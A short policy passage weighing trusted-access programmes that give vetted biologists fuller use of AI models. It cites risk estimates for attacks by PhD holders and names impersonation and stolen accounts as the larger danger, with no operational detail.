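Vetting selects people with the training to carry out a dangerous plan. In Righetti's model, biologists with PhDs are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as people with a science degree but no PhD, though their rate is only 0.3 per million a year. If that rate is right, 10,000 vetted biologists would make less than one attempt every 300 years on average. AI also adds less to their ability than to a novice's. Trusted access therefore seems worth the risk if the vetting works.

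The larger danger may be someone who gains access by deception. The five biological cases Anthropic published all involved working scientists, some of whom hid who they were. A stolen account would also give a novice the access meant for an expert. To judge these programmes, outsiders would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often accounts are compromised. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that such figures are scattered across standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public.
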